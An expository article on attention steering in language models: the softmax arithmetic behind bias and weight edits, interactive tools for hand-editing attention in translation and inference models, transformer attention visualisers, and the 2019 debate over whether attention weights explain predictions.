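# Changing a language model's attention to steer its output

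## How attention works and where it can be changed

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the operation inside each layer that carries information between tokens. It computes a number for every pair of tokens, called the attention weight, which sets how much of one token's content goes into the other's updated vector.

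The model computes new attention weights for each input, so anyone with access to its internals can change them while it runs. Attention steering means changing attention during a run, without retraining, to give chosen text more or less influence on the output. Some people raise the weights on an instruction that the model often fails to follow, for example, hoping that it will then obey. Others rely on the same few lines of arithmetic to study what attention does, by altering a pattern and observing how the output changes.

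### From one attention layer to many

The neural translation models of the early 2010s encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead gave the model access to a separate vector for each source word. Before each output word, a small network scores every source word based on that word's vector and the model's current state. The model turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses the weighted sum of the source vectors as an input when predicting the next word. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75.

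An example from English-to-French translation shows why attention weights work better than a strict word-to-word match. English "the" can become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun that follows. For "the man", the translation model spread its weight over both English words and produced *l'homme*.

Cross-attention runs from one text to another. Translation models of this design, which people still built in 2017, have a single table of weights for each sentence pair, with a row for each output word and a column for each source word. A person can read the whole table at once and change one cell.

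The transformer made this much harder. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network that had read sentences word by word and used only attention to move information between words. Each attention layer has eight heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and table of weights. The encoder, which reads the source text, has six layers of self-attention, in which tokens attend to other tokens of the same text. The decoder, which writes the translation, has six more and adds cross-attention to each, so the model produces 144 tables for one sentence pair. Many later language models keep only the decoder, use only self-attention, and have far more layers, such as GPT-3 with 96.

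*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "dog" also holds information that earlier heads brought in from other words, so a large attention weight on that position in layer 20 is not quite the same as a large weight on the word "dog". If someone blocks one head's access to a word, another head may still bring in the information.

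### Queries, keys, scores and weights

Within one head the computation is short. The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The names come from looking things up: a query meets a set of keys, and each key has a value that belongs to it. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that it may draw on:

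$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The attention score is $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products tend to be large when vectors have many entries, and they suspected that very large scores would leave the network with almost no gradient to learn from.

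The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose that three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights that one token gives out form a row, and all the rows together form the head's attention pattern. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

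$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Another learned matrix maps this result back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it there.

Because each row sums to one, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores above would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how vision-language models count, concludes that boosting every token equally has no effect, so an edit has to be selective.

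### The places to intervene

Each step of the computation is a place where an experimenter can step in.

| Edit | Where it happens | Does the row still sum to one? |
|---|---|---|
| Change keys (or queries) | before the scores | yes, through the softmax |
| Add a bias to chosen scores | between scores and softmax | yes, through the softmax |
| Mask a connection by setting its score to −∞ | between scores and softmax | yes; the remaining tokens share the freed weight in proportion |
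| Scale chosen weights | after the softmax | only if the editor renormalises |
| Overwrite weights | after the softmax | only if the new row sums to one |

The ordinary transformer uses masking. A model that writes from left to right must not attend to later tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of those connections to −∞, and their weights become 0 because $e^{-\infty}$ is 0. Attention knockout uses the same method to mask connections that the model would normally have. It blocks attention from chosen tokens to other chosen tokens to see what the output loses.

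Adding a bias is gentler and can be narrowly targeted. *COMPASS* (2025), a system for reducing hallucinations, adds a bias only to the scores of tokens in the supplied context, only in selected heads, and only in the last row, which the model uses to predict the next token.

Edits made after the softmax need more care. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents PASTA, a method for steering a model towards text that the user marks. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weights of all unmarked tokens by a small factor α, then renormalises each row by dividing it by its new total. Without renormalisation, the row would sum to less than one and the head's whole output would shrink, so the editor could not tell whether an effect came from the shift in attention or from the smaller output. The same caution applies to *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues,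 2018), a tool that lets a user overwrite the attention weights behind a single translated word.

Changing the keys seems less direct, but it works with fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention, which never store the full table of weights and so leave nothing to scale afterwards. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) introduces SEKA, which edits the keys of marked tokens before the model computes any scores. Adding a vector $\Delta_j$ to the key of token $j$ adds $q_i \cdot \Delta_j / \sqrt{d}$ to its score with token $i$, so the edit acts as a bias whose size depends on both tokens. The vector must differ from token to token. *DISCO* (2025) contains a proof that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, since every score in a row shifts by the same amount.

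Key editing does not suit every model. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) instead adds a plain bias to the attention scores, partly because its model normalises queries and keys before multiplying them. Adding a bias after the multiplication preserves the scale the model learned, whereas editing the keys may not. The plain bias also works with FlashAttention.

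### What a bias does to the weights

Suppose an editor has marked a span of the input to emphasise. In row $i$ of one head's attention matrix, let $m$ be the attention mass on the span (the sum of the weights on its tokens), and let $Z = \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$ be the softmax total. The exponentials of the span's scores then add up to $mZ$, and those of the other tokens' scores add up to $(1-m)Z$.

Now add a number $b$ to every score in the span. Since $e^{s+b} = e^b e^s$, this multiplies the span's exponentials by $e^b$ and leaves the others alone. The new mass is $e^b mZ$ divided by the new total, $e^b mZ + (1-m)Z$, and $Z$ cancels:

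$$m' = \frac{m\,e^b}{m\,e^b + 1 - m}$$

Adding a bias $b$ to a span's scores before the softmax is equivalent to multiplying the span's weights by $e^b$ after the softmax and then renormalising. The multiplication changes the span's total weight from $m$ to $m e^b$ and leaves the rest at $1-m$, so renormalising divides every weight by $m e^b + 1 - m$. This gives the same result as the bias, both for the span as a whole and for each token in it.

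In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) express several steering methods in a common form, as a bias added to attention scores. PASTA multiplies the unmarked tokens' weights by α, which is equivalent to adding $\log \alpha$ to their scores or $-\log \alpha$ to the scores of the marked tokens. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, which multiplies the marked span's weights by 100 relative to the rest, a bias of about 4.6. If the span had 0.10 of a head's attention, this raises its share to about 0.92.

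A milder edit with $e^b = 4$ (a bias of about 1.39) raises a mass of $m = 0.10$ to $0.4 / 1.3$, or about 0.31. The mass roughly triples instead of quadrupling because the row has to sum to one and the boosted span is part of the total. The same bias raises 0.01 to about 0.04, 0.50 to 0.80, and 0.90 to about 0.97. A moderate boost therefore adds little mass when the head starts with almost none of its attention on the span or almost all of it there.

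What stays constant across these cases is the effect on the odds, the ratio of mass inside the span to mass outside it:

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = e^b \cdot \frac{m}{1-m}$$

*MORE* (2026), a method for putting several subjects into one generated image, relies on the odds form because it holds for any scores the head produces. The formula also gives the bias needed to reach a chosen attention weight. Raising a span's weight from 0.10 to 0.50 means raising its odds from 1/9 to 1, which takes a bias of $\log 9$, about 2.2. A mask sets a token's weight to zero, which no finite bias can do.

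Zhang and colleagues use the word "scores", somewhat confusingly, for the attention weights that come out of the softmax. They warn against adding a large constant to the scores of the marked tokens because this would make them nearly uniform and lose information. The warning does not apply to a bias added before the softmax. That bias multiplies every weight in the span by the same factor, so a token with twice the weight of another in the span keeps twice the weight.

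### Why the values matter

A head's output depends on the values as well as the attention mass. Suppose for simplicity that each value is a single number, 2 for the marked span and 0 for everything else. Before the edit, the head's output is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. With $e^b = 4$, it rises to about 0.62. If every token had the value 2, the output would be 2 both before and after the edit, even though the weights change substantially. If the span had the value 0 and the other tokens 2, the boost would lower the output from 1.80 to about 1.38.

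One line covers all three cases. Write $\bar v_S$ for the average value within the span and $\bar v_R$ for the average over the remaining tokens, each average taken in proportion to the attention weights. A uniform bias on the span leaves both averages alone, so the output changes by

$$o' - o = (m' - m)(\bar v_S - \bar v_R)$$

The edit controls where a head reads, but not what it moves. Elhage and colleagues explain that the two are separable, because the queries and keys determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves. Where a head reads is also easier to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, while a value is a dense vector whose entries need not correspond to anything with a name.

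In real models, the values vary enough to matter. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a transformer that reads text and fills in missing words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. They measured the length of each token's value vector after the output matrix, then multiplied it by the attention weight to estimate the token's contribution. Within a head, the lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. The separator, a marker token that BERT's input format places after each passage, received very large weights, but its vectors were short where the weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its contribution was small. Ordinary words showed almost no such relation (−0.06). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, with no matching difference in their weights. Much of how BERT separates important tokens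 from unimportant ones is therefore not visible in the attention pattern.

The formulas above are exact for one row of one head, given its inputs, but they can't predict the final text with certainty. The edited head adds a changed vector to the residual stream, and every later layer computes its queries, keys and values from that stream. The same bias applied in all layers also starts from a different $m$ in each. *MORE* acknowledges this limit in its own derivation and relies on measurement to determine the effect on the finished image.

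### Other ways to change what a model writes

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, sort steering methods by whether they change the model's parameters, the procedure for choosing output tokens, the prompt, the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), or the activations (the vectors the model computes as it runs).

Rewording the prompt is the most familiar way to steer a model's output. It also works through attention, since later tokens draw on the new words. But new words bring new keys and values, and the writer doesn't directly specify how attention shifts as a result. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting itself as a change to the activations, with a different size at each token. An attention edit leaves the prompt as it is and changes only how much weight the model gives to parts of it, such as the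 instruction.

Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its learned matrices for every input until someone reverses the change. An attention edit applies only during one run, can be limited to one row of one head, and leaves the original model unchanged.

Activation steering, the method most similar to changing attention, adds a vector to the model's hidden states, usually the residual stream, while the parameters stay fixed. Turner and colleagues run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one set from the other. They then multiply the difference by a strength coefficient and add it at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations by GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) contained wedding-related words, compared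 with about 2% without the vector.

In that experiment, the prompt need not mention weddings because the added vector introduces the topic. By contrast, a head with edited attention weights still outputs a weighted average of values computed from the input, so attention steering can make a model draw more on an instruction only if that instruction is already in the prompt.

Activation steering also changes attention, even though it leaves the attention computation itself unedited, because a vector added to the residual stream alters the next layer's queries, keys and values. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied a variant that adds the vector only to the queries, so both its benefit and its damage come from shifting attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally held 80% of the attention mass. Steering often drew mass away from them,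 more so at higher strengths, and the paper links this to the loss of reasoning ability that steering tends to cause. Removing the main directions in which keys differ from each other from the steering vector restored reasoning scores, but removing directions that covered as little as 20% of the variation already eliminated most of the steering effect.

### Why an edit tests cause

A plot of attention weights shows where a head attended on one input, but not whether that attention affected the output. If the plot shows a large weight from "she" to "doctor", the head may have moved information that was essential to the output, or a vector that had almost no effect on it. An experimenter can test this by running the model twice on the same text with the same parameters, changing only that attention weight in the second run. Any difference in the output then comes from the edit. In 2018, Strobelt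 and colleagues gave this as one purpose of their tool, which was meant to let users ask what would have happened if an intermediate result had been different.

A token's attention weight doesn't always show how much changing it will affect the output. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT's separator token receives remarkably large weights, but that changing them made no difference to BERT's predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues could explain the second finding by the short vectors that these weights multiply. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does. The edited span's values may have resembled those of the other tokens, as in the example where every token had the value 2, or the same information may have reached the output through a head that the experimenter didn't edit.

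## Editing attention by hand, 2017–2018

In 2017 and 2018, three research groups built interactive tools that let a person overwrite a model's attention weights and see how the output changed. The tools were mainly for developers trying to find out why a language model had made a particular mistake. Editing the weights by hand was practical because most of the models still had a single table of attention weights for each pair of texts, such as a sentence and its translation.

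### Sliders in a translation decoder

*Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) presented a web interface to two translation models, one from German to English and one from English to Korean. The English-to-Korean model came from Papago, the translation service of NAVER, where all three researchers worked.

The attention works much as in Bahdanau and colleagues' model. Before each output word, the decoder has a state $h$, and each source word has a vector $m_i$ and an attention weight $w_i$. A further network takes $h$ and the weighted sum $\tilde m = \sum_i w_i m_i$ and computes a probability for every possible next word.

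Lee and colleagues modified the decoder to accept any weights the user supplied instead of the ones it computed. The interface shows the weights as bars, each with a circle the user can drag, and recomputes the next word's probabilities after every change. The state $h$ stays the same, so any difference in the probabilities must come from $\tilde m$.

Their main example is the sentence "As a bass player, he is known for his highly distinctive tone and phrasing." Korean has different words for tone of voice (*eojo*) and the timbre of an instrument (*eumsaek*). The model gave a high probability to *eojo*, the wrong word for a bass player, when "highly" and "tone" had high attention weights, and to *eumsaek* when "distinctive" had a high weight.

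It's a little surprising that "distinctive" matters here, since "bass" settles the meaning. Lee and colleagues say the model now recognises "tone" in its musical context. That may be right, but an encoder's vector for one word also reflects the words around it, so the vector for "distinctive" could contain information about "tone", "bass", or both. The edit shows that something in that vector favours "timbre", but doesn't show which word it came from.

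### Searching for the weights that favour a word

The user can also pick an output word $y$, such as *eumsaek*, and have the tool search for the attention weights $w$ that make it most probable. The tool maximises $\log p(y \mid w)$, with every $w_i$ at least zero and the weights summing to one.

A gradient step taken directly on the weights can violate those two conditions by making a weight negative or changing the sum. Lee and colleagues therefore took the steps on the scores, which can be any numbers, and used the softmax to turn the new scores into valid weights. They started from $s_i = \log w_i$. Since $e^{\log w_i} = w_i$, the search began at the model's own weights.

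The derivative of the softmax shows what each step does. Let $u_i$ be the rate at which $\log p(y \mid w)$ rises as $w_i$ rises. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s_i} = w_i \Big( u_i - \sum_j w_j u_j \Big)$$

A source word's score goes up if extra weight on that word would help more than the current weighted average. Suppose that three source words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their $u_i$ are 1, 2 and 4. The average is 1.6, so the gradients are −0.36, 0.12 and 0.24. After a step of size 1, the weights are about 0.47, 0.38 and 0.14. Extra weight on the third word would help most, but its weight rises by only 0.04 because each gradient is proportional to the word's current weight. The search is therefore slow to shift attention to a source word that had little weight at first, and the result may depend on when the search stops.

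Lee and colleagues also ran the search on whole sentences, because they found the original weights of the English–Korean model hard to interpret. Korean and English order words differently, and an English sentence often has several good Korean translations with quite different word orders. The sentence about the bass player can begin with the Korean for "bass" or for "he", and the model gave both a high probability. Its attention weights at that step were 0.14 on "bass" and 0.07 on "he".

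The decoder computes these weights before it chooses a word, so the same weights have to work for both possible openings. Lee and colleagues concluded that a row of weights resembles a mixture of the alignments of several possible translations more than the alignment between the source and the finished translation. Once the output is fixed, the search can find weights that favour it, and in their example these weights showed more clearly which words correspond.

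The explanation is plausible, but "bass" and "he" together have only 0.21 of the weight, so these two openings can't account for most of the row. The clearer picture also may not show how the model worked, because the search starts from the finished translation and looks for weights that support it. It will tend to favour source words that could have produced each output word, whether or not they had much influence when the model wrote it.

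### Attention as one suspect among several

A year later, Strobelt and colleagues included the same kind of edit in Seq2Seq-Vis, crediting Lee and colleagues with the basic prototype. Theirs was a broader debugging tool, and it treats a translation as the work of five stages:

1. The encoder turns the source words into vectors.
2. The decoder turns the words written so far into vectors.
3. Attention matches the decoder's vectors with the encoder's.
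4. The prediction step computes a probability for every possible next word.
5. Beam search assembles the whole translation. It keeps the $K$ best partial translations, extends each of them by a word, and again keeps the best $K$.

A mistake can come from any of these stages. A short companion paper, *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), lists attention to the wrong word as one type of error, along with poor vectors for a word and poor choices at the end, in the probabilities or the search.

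To change the attention, the user switches to a special mode, selects an output word, and clicks the source words that should have more weight. Repeated clicks add more weight. Applying the change overwrites the original weights at that position, and the tool shows the new result for comparison with the old one.

Strobelt and colleagues illustrated these steps with a small model that rewrites dates in a standard form, turning "March 25, 2000" into 2000-03-25. In their example, the model is about to write the last digits of a year, and its attention is split between an 8 and a 9 in the input. The user selects the output digit, clicks the preferred input digit, and applies the change. Dates suit this demonstration because it is obvious which input digit an output digit should come from, whereas in ordinary translation the right source word is often a matter of judgement.

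Another experiment tested how the date model tells March from May, without editing its attention. The two input dates differed only in the month. When producing the month digit, the model attended to "r" and "c" in "March" and to "y" in "May", which makes sense because both names begin with "Ma".

The paper's main case also doesn't use attention editing. In it, the model translates the German sentence *Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird*, which means that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model left out *dunkel* ("dark") and wrote that the journey begins "when it gets to the streets".

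Strobelt and colleagues worked through the stages as a developer might. They first looked up the twenty vectors in the training examples closest to the encoder's vector for *dunkel*. Most came from similar uses of the word, so the encoder seemed fine. The same check on the decoder's vectors showed that "dark" would fit after "gets". The attention plot had a thick line from that position to *dunkel*, so they ruled out attention as well. The prediction step ranked "to" only slightly above "dark".

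The beam search, however, had never included "dark". Even a close second choice can drop out, because it competes for the $K$ places with the extensions of every other partial translation. When the user clicked on "dark" to force the search to include it, the rest of the translation was correct. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the beam was probably too narrow.

The forced word is good evidence that the model could produce the right sentence. The evidence that attention didn't cause the error is weaker. It is only a line in a plot, and a large attention weight can multiply a vector that adds little to the output. The high probability of "dark" is also inconclusive, because "when it gets dark" is such a common English phrase that a decoder might predict it with little help from the German. The tool's attention edit could have tested this. If moving the weight away from *dunkel* had made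 "dark" much less probable, that would have shown that the prediction depended on attention to *dunkel*.

Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to recognise an attention error. When a larger German–English model produced "he", it attended partly to *er*, the German for "he", but also to later words, including the distant verb *gesprochen* ("spoken"). Strobelt and colleagues attribute this to the model looking ahead to the next word, while Lee and colleagues attribute it to several translations still being possible. Under either explanation, a weight that looks misplaced may be part of a correct translation, so a user who changes it could make the output worse.

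### Editing an alignment matrix

*Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented a Python library for building similar tools for tasks other than translation. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) described a fuller system for one task, natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they are related. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two disagree, and neutral otherwise. For example, "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit" but is neutral towards "A boy ate a Fuji apple".

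The model has an encoder, an attention stage and a classifier. The attention stage compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis and produces a matrix. Each row holds one premise word's weights for the words of the hypothesis, and a high weight means the model has aligned the two words. The classifier uses the alignments and the word vectors to choose a label.

In NLIZE, the user clicks on a cell of the attention matrix and moves a slider to change its weight. The tool then rescales the row so that its weights sum to 1. If a row contains 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the user sets the first weight to zero, the other two become 0.75 and 0.25, so removing one alignment also strengthens the others.

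The classifier gives a probability for each of the three labels. NLIZE plots these probabilities as a point in a triangle with one corner per label, so the user can see them shift even when the predicted label stays the same.

Both papers include an edit that corrected a wrong label. The premise was "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea", and the hypothesis was "A woman is drinking green tea." The model labelled the pair as entailment, although the premise doesn't mention the kind of tea. The attention matrix aligned the "green" of the jacket with the "green" of the tea. The tool also displays the grammatical structure of each sentence, which showed that the two words describe different things, but the model had no access to that information. When the user set the alignment between the two words to zero, the label changed to neutral, the correct label.

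A second edit only partly worked. The premise was about a child making a snowball "in a large pile of snow", and the hypothesis repeated it almost word for word, with "heap" in place of "pile". The correct label was entailment, but the model predicted neutral. The model had aligned the two words poorly, so the user aligned them by hand. This moved the point in the triangle from the neutral region only as far as the boundary between neutral and entailment.

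Better alignment helped, so the original alignment was probably part of the cause of the mistake. But even with the right words aligned, the classifier still didn't treat "heap of snow" as clearly the same as "pile of snow". Liu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the problem may come from the encoder or the word vectors it starts from.

In another example, the model correctly labeled the pair "A couple is taking a break from bicycling" and "sisters sit next to their bikes" as neutral, even though it had aligned "taking" with "next", which makes no sense. An odd alignment therefore doesn't by itself show that the answer is wrong, or that the alignment had much influence on the answer.

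### Retraining one stage at a time

NLIZE offers another way to correct a label, which changes the model's parameters. The user drags the point in the triangle to the right label, and the program looks for a small change to the parameters that will produce it. It minimises

$$C \, J(W') + \lVert W' - W_o \rVert^2$$

where $W_o$ stands for the original parameters and $W'$ for the new ones. $J$ is the model's loss, which is low when the new parameters give the label the user asked for. The second term penalises large changes, and $C$ sets how much the program cares about the label compared with staying close to the original model.

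The user can allow or forbid changes in each of the three stages, which gives seven combinations that allow at least one change. Liu and colleagues tried all seven on a pair that the model had labelled as entailment when the correct label was neutral. Six moved the prediction close to the neutral corner. The seventh, which changed only the attention stage, failed to correct the label.

As a preliminary explanation, the experts who worked with the tool suggested that the attention stage mostly combines the meanings of words, while the encoder and classifier can change those meanings or how the model uses them. They added that attention is still useful because the model needs some way to combine meanings.

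Changing attention alone was enough in the green jacket example, but retraining the attention parameters failed here. A hand edit can set an alignment directly to zero for one pair of sentences, whereas retraining changes parameters that affect the scores of many word pairs at once, and the training objective penalizes every change. This search, with this penalty, didn't find attention parameters that gave the right label, but a suitable set of attention weights may still have existed.

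The comparison between the stages also doesn't fully separate their effects, because the attention stage computes its scores from the encoder's output. Changing the encoder can therefore change the alignments too. When retraining only the encoder corrected the label, part of the effect may have come through attention. The experiment covered only one pair of sentences, so it supports running a larger study but doesn't show what attention does in general.

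### What a handful of cases can show

The groups tested their tools on very few people. Liu and colleagues had five doctoral students with a background in language processing use their library for 30 minutes each. Most said it helped them refine their questions and find possible problems with the model, but some thought it gave too little guidance to people who didn't already know the model well.

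The NLIZE paper reports feedback from nine people. Four visualisation researchers watched a demonstration and commented on the interface, and five doctoral students in language processing each tried the tool for half an hour. One student found an example where both the label and the alignment were wrong, corrected the alignment, and saw that the label was still wrong. The participants found the tool convenient, but their comments don't show whether people diagnose errors more accurately with it than without it.

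Strobelt and colleagues could report only early public interest in Seq2Seq-Vis, which had more than 5,500 page views and 156 GitHub stars two months after its release. Lee and colleagues gave examples of what their tool could do, but no user study.

In the green jacket case, the single successful edit shows that the label for that pair of sentences depended causally on the attention weights.

It's less certain that the alignment between the two "greens" was the cause. Because the tool renormalises the row, the edit also gave more weight to the other words of the hypothesis, and one of those increases could have changed the label. A useful control would be to remove another alignment of similar size and run the classifier again. If that also changed the label to neutral, the prediction may have been easy to change.

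This is a serious possibility for some of the cases in NLIZE. The tool found fragile predictions by replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms and counting how often the label changed, which is how it turned up the "pile" and "heap" pair. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of the most fragile predictions were close to the boundary between two labels, where almost any small change might be enough. The papers also don't report how many attempts were made, so the successful examples don't show how often the edits work.

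NLIZE ran its synonym test on a development set of about 10,000 sentence pairs, but its users edited attention one pair at a time. One participant suggested letting users examine several similar examples together. Applying the same attention-editing rule to many inputs would have given a success rate. Such rates became important in the dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention explains a model's output.

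### Tools for transformers

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a tool that displays attention in BERT and GPT-2. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 attention patterns for a single input. BertViz can show all of them as thumbnails, draw the attention of one or more heads in a layer as lines between words, and show how the entries of a head's queries and keys combine into its attention weights.

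BertViz doesn't let the user change these weights. Vig listed that as future work and cited all three groups of hand editors. In one of his examples, he gave GPT-2 two prompts in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, one continuing with "She" and the other with "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The model's continuations were consistent with "She" being the nurse and "He" the doctor. Vig suggested that the head may help resolve pronouns in a way that reflects gender bias. A user able to edit the weights could have tested this by moving the attention of "She" from "nurse" to "doctor" and checking whether the continuation changed.

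*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) also doesn't let users edit attention weights, although Strobelt and Gehrmann had built that feature into Seq2Seq-Vis the year before. Users can mask a word, look at the attention of chosen heads, and search a collection of annotated text for words with similar vectors. When a user selects heads, exBERT sets the output of all the others to zero in the search query, but it doesn't change how the model runs.

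One of their findings helps explain why a person with a slider would struggle with such a model. They masked the verb "escape" in a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub "to escape the din of her city", and looked for the heads that linked it to its object, "din". No single head in the layer they examined did this, but two heads together did, though not very cleanly. A user who edited one of them and saw no change would have learned little. The model has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so a user would have a great many combinations to try.

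Later tools for transformers mostly continued to display attention. *Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) shows it next to grammatical structure, much as Liu and colleagues did, and colours each head by whether it seems to follow grammar or meaning. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots many queries and keys in a shared space so that users can look for patterns across inputs, and leaves support for causal tests to future work. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) runs GPT-2 in the browser for beginners, who can change the input text and the settings for choosing the next word. These changes affect attention only indirectly, if at all.

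The tools that did let people intervene inside a transformer usually worked on whole heads. *VisQA* (2021) shows the attention of a model that answers questions about images and lets users remove heads to see whether the answer changes. An undated forum post, *a push towards interactive transformer decoding*, describes a tool with controls for freezing or ablating single heads. The tool runs alongside a programming notebook, so users can also write code that changes the model's internal state and see the result in the display. Removing a head is a coarser test than changing a single attention weight because it removes everything the head contributes, but it requires only one decision per head, while editing single weights requires one for every pair of words.

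An image classification tool comes closer to the original idea of letting people choose what a model attends to. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (2024) presents an interface to a classifier that compares pictures patch by patch. Users select the patches it should focus on and see a new prediction. As the rest of the title says, this didn't always make the person and the classifier more accurate together. Selecting patches isn't the same as editing softmax weights, but the finding suggests that people may not know what a model should attend to.

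People who inspect a large language model's attention can change the prompt instead of the attention weights. *OPRA-Vis* (2025), a system for assessing the relationship between organisations and the public, adds up attention between whole sentences to show which parts of the prompt a generated sentence drew on. The user can then reword the prompt. In later steering methods, the user marks the important text and a program changes the attention. The slider for a single attention weight doesn't seem to have returned in any of these displays.

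Tools for inspecting attention have since advanced without hand editing. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a tool of the same name from the AI company Anthropic to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models. One head seemed to attend from a place to something that didn't belong with it. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. Because these experiments change the text and only measure the attention, they can show what makes a head attend to a word, but not how that attention affects the model's answer. The hand editors changed the attention itself and observed the output.

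The same head also shows what a person could miss by editing weights one at a time. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head's attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" was 0.87, which looks like an error. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and copied information about Zambia to that position. Someone who saw only the attention pattern might have set the weight on "a" to zero and so cut the head off from that information.

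## The dispute over attention as explanation, 2019–2020

By 2019, papers on language models often included a heatmap of the input text, with darker shading on words that had larger attention weights. Many readers took the shaded words to be the reason for the model's output. This assumes the output would have changed if the model had attended to other words, which hardly anyone had checked on more than a few examples. Edits like the one Liu and colleagues used to correct a label showed only that a single prediction could depend on attention.

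In 2019, several groups changed attention weights across whole test sets and often found that this barely affected the predictions. They disagreed about whether the weights a model actually used explain its answer if very different weights would have produced the same one.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied models much simpler than a transformer. An encoder turns the words into vectors, a single attention layer computes one weight per word and takes the weighted average of the vectors, and an output layer turns that average into a prediction. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector also holds information about the words around it. They used seven classification datasets, including film reviews and hospital discharge notes, as well as datasets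 for question answering and natural language inference.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, and the other was how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention and gradients agreed only moderately (τ of about 0.44), but τ rose to about 0.67 with an encoder that handled each word separately. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, using that encoder raised τ from 0.07 to 0.79 for one class and from 0.21 to 0.75 for the other. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and deletions aren't the ground truth either, so low agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong.

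In their second experiment, they kept each text's word vectors fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which with two classes is the change in the probability of either class. One negative film review had a large weight on "waste", and the model gave it a probability of 0.01 of being positive. The median change in that probability after shuffling was 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had most of the attention.

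The third experiment searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the prediction within a small distance of the original (0.01 for classification, 0.05 for question answering). It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights have no word in common. The search often came close to that maximum. For the review above, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the probability at 0.01.

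Moving the attention did change the prediction in one kind of case, when a model had classified a patient as diabetic from a discharge note. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in such notes are nearly conclusive, so the model has little else to rely on.

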